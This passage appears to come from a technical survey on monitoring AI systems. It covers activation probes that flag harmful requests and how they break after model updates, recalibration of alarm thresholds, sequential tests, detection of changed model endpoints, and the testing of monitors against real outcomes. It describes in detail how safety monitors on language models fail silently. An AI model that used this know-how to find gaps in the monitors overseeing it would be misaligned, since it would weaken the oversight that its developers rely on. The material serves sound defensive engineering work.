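The closest real counterpart to the simulation is *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. It trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to two successors of each model, an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation rotated the activations of individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°, about as much as the simulated noise did. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° across all the successors,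 but AUROC on the original test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A simple model explains why a turn of this size does so little harm. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and their means are D standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes form round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, an old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation D. A turn of 31° would lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.81. The probes on the distilled models did better than this model predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation where the angles implied 82% to 86%.

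Fine-tuning a model damaged probes more often than quantising it in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). The study trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and requests that a model should refuse, then tested them on updated versions of two models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of 840 tests after quantisation, and in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the fine-tuning method. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network. Across all updates, drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of tests for the private-data probes and 8% for the refusal probes.

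*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after a 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to refuse requests. In *SaLoRA* (2025), a probe for harmful prompts lost more than 10% of its accuracy at every layer after LoRA fine-tuning.

How a probe reads the network may explain part of the disagreement. Duan used a single token and averaged the results over six fixed layers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, averaged activations over many tokens and chose the best layer in advance. They also fine-tuned a model with LoRA, and the average AUROC at that layer did not fall by as much as 0.05 in any of nine runs.

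Refitting the probe usually recovers most of the loss. In 42 of Duan's tests, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Refitting recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. About half the loss remained after refitting, so the update had probably made the information itself harder to read.

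### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUROC can miss a serious failure because it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking of prompts stays the same, and so does AUROC, but the threshold now flags 9% of harmless prompts. If the standard deviation also grows by 20%, it flags 13%.

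Shire and Kim found this pattern in public model releases. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one. These are five of their 18 comparisons:

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
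| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the fourth, the probe missed most harmful prompts after the update. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. CKA was no better as a warning, because it was at least 0.993 at every layer for the two Llama base models even though their false alarms tripled.

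### Carrying an error probe to a new model

Most of these probes detect a property of the prompt, which stays the same when the model changes, but an error probe detects the model's mistakes, which can change. Suppose the old model got 100 test questions wrong, and the new one gets 60 of them right but gets 20 others wrong. A probe that still identified the old model's errors perfectly would flag 100 questions, of which only 40 are now errors, and would miss the 20 new ones.

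In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) measured this difference by moving probes between entirely different language models. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. A probe that detects unsafe prompts had an AUROC of 0.97 after the move, compared with 0.98 for one trained on the new model.

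They also tested a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. Its AUROC was 0.62 after the move, compared with 0.82 for a logistic probe trained on the new model. A simpler probe, based on the difference between class means, had an AUROC of 0.71 after the move, compared with 0.78 when trained on the new model. Part of the loss arose because the old and new models often changed their answers on different prompts, which aligning their activations cannot correct.

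Successive versions of one model may share more of their errors than different models do. Shire and Kim mention a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training of the model mostly shifted the probes' scores and preserved their ranking. Even so, a developer should grade the new model's answers before relying on an error probe trained on an earlier version.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

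Users who reach a model through a text interface may not know when it changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, detect changes by repeatedly sending the same prompts. Each round takes 800 short requests, with several answers per prompt, and a separate model turns each answer into a vector. For each prompt, they compare the old answers x with the new answers y using the *energy distance*,

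E = 2 avg‖x − y‖ − avg‖x − x′‖ − avg‖y − y′‖,

where x′ and y′ are other answers from the same round as x and y. If the vectors are simply 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", and the share of "yes" rises from 10% to 40%, then E = 0.84 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. With no change, E would be about 0.

They add up the distances for all prompts, then repeatedly shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two rounds. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a total at least as large as the original total.

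If hourly tests at the 5% level were independent, they would produce at least one false alarm on 71% of days. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence using *e-values*, which average at most 1 when nothing has changed. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. For independent tests, the running product of e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 without a real change. But their system compares every round with the same baseline, so the tests are not independent, and an unusual baseline could affect them all.

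In controlled tests, the monitor detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation by the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change in the randomness setting, from 0.7 to 0.6. In live monitoring in November 2025, nearly every round triggered an alarm for one company hosting the Kimi K2 model, while the monitor found no changes in the service run by the model's own developer. The monitor flagged another host in December, and that company confirmed it had switched hardware provider after a machine failed.

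This method detects changes in outputs, which don't always match changes in activations. In the swapped-coordinates example, every answer stays the same, but the probe still fails. If the activations are accessible, checking them directly is better.

### Checks and repairs after an update

A developer can tie each monitor to one version of the network and test it whenever something changes:

1. Store the monitor with an identifier for the exact weights, along with the tokeniser, prompt template, number format, layer and token position. Refuse to score if any of these differ.
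2. Keep a fixed check set of inputs with their old activations and scores. Run it through the new network and look for invalid numbers and for differences larger than rounding would cause.
3. Count how many normal cases in the check set now raise an alarm. If some cases have labels that still apply, recompute AUROC too.
4. Reset the threshold if only the alarm rate has changed. Refit the probe if the ranking has become worse.

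Shire and Kim tested the third step over many layers, treating a threshold as broken if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts identified 94% of the broken thresholds and correctly classified 89% of the others as unbroken. A rule based on a fall in AUROC identified 2% of the broken thresholds.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where it was tried. A reset cannot restore detection that the update has weakened. In the Mistral case (first row of the table), the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

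When the old labels are no longer available, one option is alignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones. Duan learned such a map from unlabelled prompts run through both versions, and it repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests. The standard was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one common form of this map left the false-positive rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so the threshold still needs to be reset after alignment.

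When the feature extractor changes, a distance monitor needs a new reference set, so the developer has to keep the original inputs as well as their activations. For an agent, the inputs may not be enough, because old transcripts contain actions that the old agent chose, and the new one may act differently. After a large update, the developer should collect new trusted runs.

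## Setting the alarm threshold

A developer can choose the score threshold for an alarm without any labelled failures. The usual method, which D3M and the booking-agent monitor both follow, is to set it at a high quantile of the scores of normal cases, such as the value that 5% of them exceed.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* adjusts the quantile slightly so that it carries a guarantee for new cases. The developer scores n normal cases that played no part in fitting the signal, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

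k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the acceptable false-positive rate. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 2.1, a new case that scores 2.3 raises an alarm.

This works if the score of a new normal case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the original 99. It then has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, which is where it must land to exceed the 95th-lowest of the original scores. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, or even on whether they detect failures. Random numbers would also give a false-positive rate of 5%, but they would catch only 5% of failures. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calibrates a toxicity score on harmless online comments alone. With α at 10%, it caught 70% of the toxic ones.

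With fewer than 19 normal cases and α = 0.05, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. In nine sets out of ten, the true false-positive rate lies between about 2% and 9% with 99 scores, and between about 4% and 6% with 999. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, under which the true rate exceeds α in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. With 99 scores, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this raises the threshold from the 95th smallest score to the 98th.

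The guarantee requires the new normal case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition, but normal cases of a new kind may not. If a clinic calibrates on equal numbers of infants and adults but then sees almost only adults, the false-positive rate can rise or fall. If the change is known, the developer can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration scores of adults. For slow drift, Angelopoulos and Bates describe giving more weight to recent scores. A monitor without labels can't safely do this with live scores, because any undetected failures among them would raise the threshold.

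### Repeated checks during a run

A robot monitor computes a score at every step. If 5% of normal steps exceed the threshold, a successful 500-step run will exceed it about 25 times.

Mahato and Ren set the threshold of their OpenVLA monitor at the 95th percentile of the step scores from runs with unaltered images. A warning began only after two crossings in a row and lasted three steps, and no new one could begin for the next five. Even so, the layer-16 probe, which had an AUROC of 0.972, averaged 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. The other probes and layers averaged 3.97 to 6.05.

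The warnings covered 2.63% of steps, which implies runs of about 380 steps. If crossings were independent, two in a row would occur about once in 420 steps, or roughly once per run. The actual count is more than three times as high, probably because high scores cluster. Some warnings may have been correct, since the policy fails in many runs even on unaltered images. But Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more.

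All this can happen even when the AUROC is high, because AUROC measures how well the score ranks pairs of steps, regardless of how many steps a run has.

### Calibrating on whole runs

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on whole runs instead of individual steps. The developer records the highest score in each successful run and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. With 99 successful runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum, and a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of raising any alarm. Steps within a run can be correlated, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. However, the threshold is higher than a per-step threshold, so the monitor misses more failures. Each run also supplies only one calibration score. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 successes in each calibration set from their real robot, too few to set a threshold with a false-positive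 rate below about 7%.

Requiring several high scores in a row filters out isolated spikes but delays the alarm slightly. The developer can calibrate this rule too. If the rule requires two high scores in a row, the developer replaces each step's score with the lower of that score and the previous one, then takes the highest value in the run. This value exceeds the threshold if and only if two consecutive scores do.

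Scores may also rise at predictable points in a successful run, for instance when the gripper closes. Suppose they average 0.2 while the arm reaches for an object and 0.6 while it grips, and rarely go more than 0.2 above the average. A constant threshold would have to be about 0.8, so a suspicious 0.5 during the reach would go unnoticed. A *time-varying band* sets the threshold at

t(step) = average score of successful runs at that step + q,

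which here gives 0.4 and then 0.8. The developer finds q by applying the conformal rule to each run's largest excess over the average. Xu and colleagues also let the margin vary over time, and *FailureSpot* (2026) uses such a band on robot policies.

A constant threshold can catch more failures than a band. When Podolinsky and colleagues applied both methods to their VLA-TUG probe with a target false-positive rate of 20%, the constant threshold flagged 72.9% of failures on familiar tasks by the time the failures began, compared with 54.4% for the band. The actual false-positive rates were similar, at 19.2% for the constant threshold and 18.0% for the band. This may be because runs reach the same stage at different steps, so the average at each step mixes different stages.

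Bands also depend on calibration runs that resemble deployment runs, as FAIL-Detect's false alarms on real robots showed. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distractor objects and reworded instructions to the calibration set of a SAFE detector. This raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in all four settings, but by no more than 0.04. In both real-robot settings, F1 was still below what flagging every run would achieve (0.448 against 0.732, and 0.753 against 0.765). Adding altered runs can adjust the threshold only for the kinds of change the developer anticipated.

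### Sequential tests

A *sequential test* accumulates evidence over the steps of a run. Sadhuka and colleagues compute

M_t = p_fail(scores up to step t) / p_success(scores up to step t),

the ratio of how likely the scores so far are in failed runs and in successful ones. If the ratio is exact, it has the same property as the running product of e-values: a successful run has at most a chance α of ever reaching 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

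Suppose each step's score is either high or low, independently of the others, and is high with probability 0.4 in failed runs and 0.2 in successful ones. A high score then multiplies M by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a low one multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the first five scores are all high, M reaches 16 after the fourth and 32 after the fifth, which raises an alarm.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio from labelled successes and failures, and the 1/α limit is not guaranteed to hold for an estimate. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use their stricter quantile rule to set the threshold from the highest M_t in each successful run.

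Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this test with a single threshold calibrated on whole runs. They used scores from a separate model that checks each step to monitor language models solving mathematics problems. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions on average about halfway through. The sequential tests caught at least as many errors, but much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models. The single threshold also needs no labelled failures for calibration, so it is the natural first choice for a run with a clear end.

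A service that runs indefinitely has no highest score on which to calibrate the threshold. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets the appropriate standard for this case, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm must be at most α.

### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

A threshold so high that no score ever crosses it would satisfy every false-alarm guarantee above. To limit missed failures as well, Podolinsky and colleagues use *Learn-then-Test*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced for controlling the error rates of trained models. It has three steps:

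1. List candidate thresholds, and for each one start from the hypothesis that it misses its target.
2. Compute a p-value, the chance of calibration results at least this good if the hypothesis were true.
3. Accept the thresholds with small enough p-values, correcting for the number of tests, so that the chance of accepting any bad threshold is at most δ.

VLA-TUG has two targets. At most a share α of successful runs may raise an alarm, and the monitor must flag at least a share β of failed runs at or before the failure onset. Each threshold gets a p-value for each target. Podolinsky and colleagues test 181 thresholds with δ = 0.1 and accept those whose larger p-value is at most 0.0025. They then choose the accepted threshold that catches the most failures early.

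With α = 20%, β = 35%, and 80 successful and 100 failed calibration runs (about the size of the paper's sets), an accepted threshold may raise alarms on at most 6 of the 80 successes (7.5%). Seven alarms would give a p-value of 0.005, which is too high. The threshold must also flag at least 50 of the 100 failures in time. If no threshold does both, the method returns none. This can happen because the probe is weak or because there are too few runs to show that it is good enough.

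The second target requires labelled failures with their onset times, since successful runs contain no information about how many failures a threshold misses.

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TUG in 14 runs of the experiment, each with its own data split. They used the same probe to compare Learn-then-Test with the two conformal methods (the constant threshold on run maxima and the time-varying band). The last three columns give the share of runs in which the false-alarm target held on unseen tasks. For Learn-then-Test, this share includes only certified runs.

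| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Run maxima | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

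For targets of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. The false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the certified runs. The paper gives "at most 21%" for the baselines. This is correct for run maxima at these targets, although the band reached 29% once. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified run.

The number of refusals depends partly on the design, because Podolinsky and colleagues chose for each row the highest detection target they could certify in at least half the runs. A stricter target would have led to more refusals.

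Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from a larger safety margin. With a 20% target, it had a false-positive rate of 15.5% on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures early. Run maxima with a 10% target gave similar rates of 15.6% and 35.3%, respectively. A developer without labelled failures could get much of the same protection by setting a lower false-positive target than necessary, but would have no guarantee on missed failures and no warning if the probe was too weak. None of the guarantees formally covers unseen tasks. The percentages are also rough, because six of the 14 runs shared just two sets of unseen tasks.

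### How often an alarm is right

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know the probability that the run is really failing. Let π be the share of runs that fail, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Among all runs, πT are failures with an alarm and (1 − π)F are successes with an alarm, so

P(failure given alarm) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 2% of runs fail, and the monitor catches 80% of failures with a false-positive rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs, it flags 16 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 successes, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 25%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% leaves about 10 false alarms and raises precision to 62%. Catching every failure at the 5% rate would raise it only to 29%. When failures are rare, reducing false alarms usually helps precision more than catching more failures does.

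All three rates must refer to the same unit. If 5% is the rate per step, nearly every long run raises an alarm, so an alarm is almost useless for telling whether the run is failing.

Learn-then-Test guarantees a minimum for T and a maximum for F, so putting these limits into the formula gives a lower bound on precision. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58% to 71%, but more than half of their calibration runs were failures. With the targets of 20% and 35% and a failure rate of 2%, the bound would be about 3%.

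### Choosing a response

An alarm can lead to a log entry, a question to the user, a handover to a person or a stronger model, or a full stop. If responding costs c and prevents a loss L when the failure is real, it is worthwhile when

P(failure given the score) × L > c.

For the booking agent, asking the customer to confirm a change takes a few seconds, so a modest probability of failure justifies it. Handing the case to staff takes more time, and stopping the agent may lose a booking that would have gone through. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for logging and higher ones for responses that take more time or risk losing a booking.

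The relevant probability of failure is that of cases just above the threshold, which is usually lower than the average over all alarms. Suppose that raising the threshold in the example cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% but also cuts detection from 80% to 60%. Per 1,000 runs, the lower threshold catches 4 more failures and causes about 39 more false alarms. Those 43 extra responses are justified only if the benefit of preventing one failure is more than about 11 times the burden of one response. If a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm, a developer with labelled failures can instead apply the quantile rule to those failures, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of them go unflagged.

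On one dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues ended a software agent's runs when they looked likely to fail, and kept up to 90% of its original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. For a robot, stopping automatically can prevent many successes. When Mahato and Ren ended each run at the layer-16 probe's first warning, they aborted about 91 of 100 runs with the black rectangle. Without the monitor, 17 of 100 such runs had succeeded, so at least eight of the aborted runs would probably have succeeded. Pausing or repeating the last action let the run continue, but neither addresses the cause of the failure.

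## Testing the signal against real outcomes

A threshold can meet its target false-positive rate and still raise alarms on the wrong cases, so the developer has to compare the alarms with actual outcomes. First, the developer freezes the feature extractor, layer, reference set, formula and threshold, and writes down what will count as a failure, how early an alarm has to come and which cases to exclude. The monitor then scores new cases. After the scoring, someone collects the outcomes, preferably without seeing the scores, and matches them to the alarms.

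Fixing the evaluation rules before seeing the results prevents anyone from choosing rules that make the monitor look better. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, did this for a monitor that checks the text a live language-model agent system sends to its user. Before reading the live results, Wu decided which days would count, how to judge an alarm and how to report a period with no alarms. The first day of live alarms was the most tempting to include, but the rules excluded it because its record lacked a required field.

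### From familiar cases to a live trial

| Test | What success would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | The signal can separate failures from successes | OpenVLA probe, tested on the layouts and seeds used to fit it |
| Held-out cases | The separation is not just memorised | Error probes on new questions from the same medical dataset, average AUROC 0.624 |
| Unseen tasks or sites | The signal does not depend on one source of data | The same probes on other medical datasets, average AUROC 0.558 |
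| Later periods | The signal survives ordinary change over time | D3M on hospital patients from 2018 to 2021 |
| Silent running | The monitor works on live data as they arrive | Wu's text monitor |
| Alarms acted on | The response improves outcomes | None of the monitors described so far |

The order reflects how closely each test resembles live use, not how much evidence it yields. Two weeks of silent testing without a failure provide less evidence about detection than 1,000 held-out cases. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on later periods, but the model's performance hardly changed, so they could only check for false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for clinical models, ending with a randomised trial and continued surveillance.

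Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, tested a failure detector on unseen workloads. The detector reads measurements of a computer's processor, memory, disk and network, not a neural network's activations. Using one processor-heavy workload, they chose 8 to 15 of 371 candidate measurements for each type of failure and set their weights. They then froze the measurements and weights and applied the detector to two other workloads, which had 95 failed runs in total. It caught 91% to 94% of the failures, with a false alarm rate below 1%. But they reset the normal ranges and the threshold using fault-free runs of each new workload, so an operator would need such runs too.

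### Errors in the outcome

The outcome can be wrong as well as the monitor, and the effect depends on where it comes from.

| Outcome | Typical error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Final database state | The task required no change, so an agent that gave up counts as successful | Successes and failures look more alike, which lowers AUROC |
| Annotated failure time | The annotator marks the failure too late | Lead times look longer, and some late alarms count as early |
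| Label written by a language model | The labeller relies on the same cues as the monitor | AUROC is too high |
| Clinical event | Staff record the event late or never | Correct alarms count as false |

Random errors can do a lot of damage when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases failed, the monitor's true AUROC is 0.90, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The cases labelled as failures then consist of 95 real failures and 45 successes, and 5 of the 860 cases labelled as successes really failed. The measured AUROC is

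0.5 + (0.90 − 0.5) × (95/140 − 5/860) = 0.77.

A language model used as a labeller can make far more errors than that. When Naagarajan and Streif asked one to rate how likely each booking run was to have failed, it gave the maximum score to 640 of 660 runs, including all 64 successes.

Clinical outcomes also take time to arrive. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four prediction systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Transfers to intensive care became known within 1 to 3 days, sepsis diagnoses within 3 to 14 days, and confirmed diagnoses in outpatient clinics within 2 to 8 weeks. An evaluation that stops too early would count some of these patients as healthy. Experts may also disagree about the diagnosis. For such cases, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several pathologists, additional tests or the patient's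 later outcome as the reference.

The developer of a batch monitor has to specify which performance measure should have fallen when the monitor raises an alarm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes shifts that a test can detect, shifts that affect information the classifier uses, and shifts that worsen a particular measure. In Kopanitsa's System A, which predicts transfers to intensive care, AUROC barely changed in the first six months (0.82 to 0.81), but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, meaning the predicted risks had become too extreme. An alarm in that period would count as correct if the chosen outcome were a loss of calibration, but as false if it were a fall in AUROC.

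### Measures for different questions

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do failures score higher than successes? | AUROC |
| How many failures will reviewers find in the time they have? | Share of failures among the cases they can review, taken in order of score |
| Will there be time to respond? | Share of all failures flagged at least that long in advance |
| How much unnecessary work will the monitor cause? | False alarms per day |

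System A shows how much the first two answers can differ. It is a clinical model rather than a failure monitor, but the same arithmetic applies. In validation, its AUROC was 0.82 but its AUPRC was 0.38, because a transfer followed only about 9% of its scores. If the scores with and without a subsequent transfer follow bell curves with equal spread, an assumption that reproduces the AUPRC, then catching 80% of the transfer cases means flagging 37% of all cases, and only one alarm in five is correct.

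The system produced 1.24 million scores, or roughly 2,000 a day. Under the same assumption, staff who could review 100 scores a day would find 27% of the cases that precede a transfer, and about half of what they reviewed would be real cases.

High precision can be just as misleading when failures are common. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent's actions become repetitive. At one threshold, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, and at a lower one it caught 85.2% with a precision of 86.4%. On one set of programming runs, it had an F1 score of 0.904 but a lift of only 1.02. If lift has its usual meaning here, precision divided by the failure rate, the alarms were right only 2% more often than random flags would be.

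Lead times should be calculated using only information available live. Dória and Campos report that warning signs appeared between 38 seconds (for hangs) and 215 seconds (for processor failures) before the failure. But they defined the first sign relative to the run's peak instability, which is known only after the run ends. Their live detector had a median lead time of 82.5 seconds on the training workload. A median over detected failures also excludes the missed ones, so a monitor that catches only slow failures can have a long median lead time.

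### A rule that always names the last step

Some monitors also try to identify the *decisive step*, the point at which a failed run became unrecoverable. Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of booking runs.

The reason is how they labelled the steps. They applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state, then looked for the agent's first change that made it impossible for those actions to reach the target state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent had stopped too early, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which is almost always at the end.

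| Agent and task | Always the last step | Step with the highest activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
| Llama-8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama-8B, retail | 96% | 12% |

The last-step rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step the replay could verify. The definition of the decisive step matters as much for language-model judges. One judge's accuracy on the second row's runs rose from 41% to 85% when Naagarajan and Streif told it that the give-up point counts as decisive.

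They therefore propose reporting *positional lift*, a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule based on position alone. To keep the comparison fair, they use half the runs to choose whether the rule always names the first, middle or last step, then measure its accuracy on the other half. Some published systems beat the positional rule. On one set of failed runs by teams of agents, the best reported accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. On another set from the same benchmark, the original paper's best method scored 8.6%, while always naming the last step scored 12.1%.

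### Time and other simple explanations

A signal that rises as a failure approaches may only be tracking the passage of time. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) tested this explanation in small networks that were still training and not yet frozen. The networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images where the colour of one corner pixel revealed the answer. A network that relied on the pixel did badly on images without it.

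A logistic regression was given nine quantities, such as loss, confidence and gradient size, measured over the last 100 training steps. It predicted whether a lasting accuracy gap of more than 5 percentage points would open between the two kinds of image within the next 200 steps. On equal numbers of positive and negative examples from held-out training runs, it was right 74% of the time. The same regression given only the step number was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With only the step number, a logistic regression can only treat risk as rising or falling steadily with time, so a more flexible time-only predictor would be a harder baseline to beat.

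Monin's study also shows that accuracy alone can fail to reveal a high rate of false alarms. Using only the latest value of each quantity lowered the predictor's accuracy from 74% to 63%. In training runs that never developed a gap, this version raised an alarm at 75% to 82% of the steps tested, compared with about 3% for the full version. When Monin applied the full predictor to a different type of network, accuracy fell to 58%. All the networks of that type in the test developed a gap, so the test could not measure false alarms in runs without one.

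Other simple explanations need their own comparisons:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result from a monitor or probe |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | The signal repeats what the output already shows | Controlling for confidence and activation norm removed 60% of the correlation between probe scores and token loss, averaged over 14 models |
| Run length | Failed runs are longer | On the booking runs, step count had an AUROC of 0.716 and activation distance 0.787 |
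| Elapsed time | Failures tend to come at a certain stage | Monin's time-only predictor was right 50% of the time |
| Task identity | Some tasks are harder | A task's past failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 over all tasks and 0.500 within a task |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure finds a signal in any labels | A GPT-2 probe's score fell from 0.292 to 0.014 |
| Untrained probe | Any reading of the activations would do | GPT-2 probes with random weights scored close to zero |

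Several of these explanations can apply at once. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* points out that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict whether an answer is right. Mishra and colleagues compared their hidden-state monitor with eight predictors that use no hidden states, testing on problem families excluded from fitting.

A random control should also get as many attempts as the method it is compared with. Naagarajan and Streif selected the few sparse-dictionary features that were active mainly in failing steps, but these features separated the runs no better than the best of an equal number of random directions.

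### Error bars from whole runs

Neighbouring steps of a run are so similar that they provide little independent evidence. In Monin's data, consecutive examples share 99 of their 100 measurements. The main test had 114 training runs with 400 examples each, or 45,600 examples in total. Treating every example as independent would give a 95% margin of error of 0.4 percentage points around 74% accuracy. Counting each run as one observation gives a margin of 8 points, which is much closer to the real uncertainty.

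A *bootstrap* over whole runs allows for this similarity:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the steps of each run together and recompute the measure.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

To compare two monitors, the developer scores both on the same runs in each draw and takes the difference. If the test set contains several runs of each task or several scores for each patient, the developer should draw whole tasks or patients rather than individual runs or scores. This applies to System A, which scored its 105,000 patients about 12 times each, and to the booking runs, which should be grouped by task.

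### Silent running beside a live system

In a silent run, the monitor scores live cases but nobody sees or acts on its alarms. This tests for problems that a stored dataset cannot reveal, such as missing inputs and delays. It can also take a long time. Suppose an agent handles 100 runs a day and 1% fail. If the monitor catches about 80% of failures, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points requires roughly 62 failures, which would take about two months to collect.

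In a trial run, Wu's monitor raised false alarms on star ratings that repeated legitimately in about ten sources. Wu corrected the rule, then ran the monitor silently for 26 days and with live alerts for the next 12. It raised no alarms in either period, so Wu reports its precision as undefined. Twelve days without an alarm are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that raises an alarm on up to 22% of days.

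The absence of alerts does not show that the monitor would catch a new failure. In offline tests, it caught all six examples of known problems but none of the four examples of new ones. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no evidence in the text the monitor reads.

A monitor may also raise no alarms because it is broken. Wu found that the setting to turn on live alarms never reached the program. After this was fixed, the monitor's findings still had no effect on the system's quality scores on the first day, although the reports stated that they did. Neither fault produced an error message. Sending a known failure through the live system would have exposed both.

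### Evidence from hospitals

Prospective tests of label-free monitors in hospitals seem to be rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few recent reports of monitoring in operation, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a literature review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor clinical models in routine practice.

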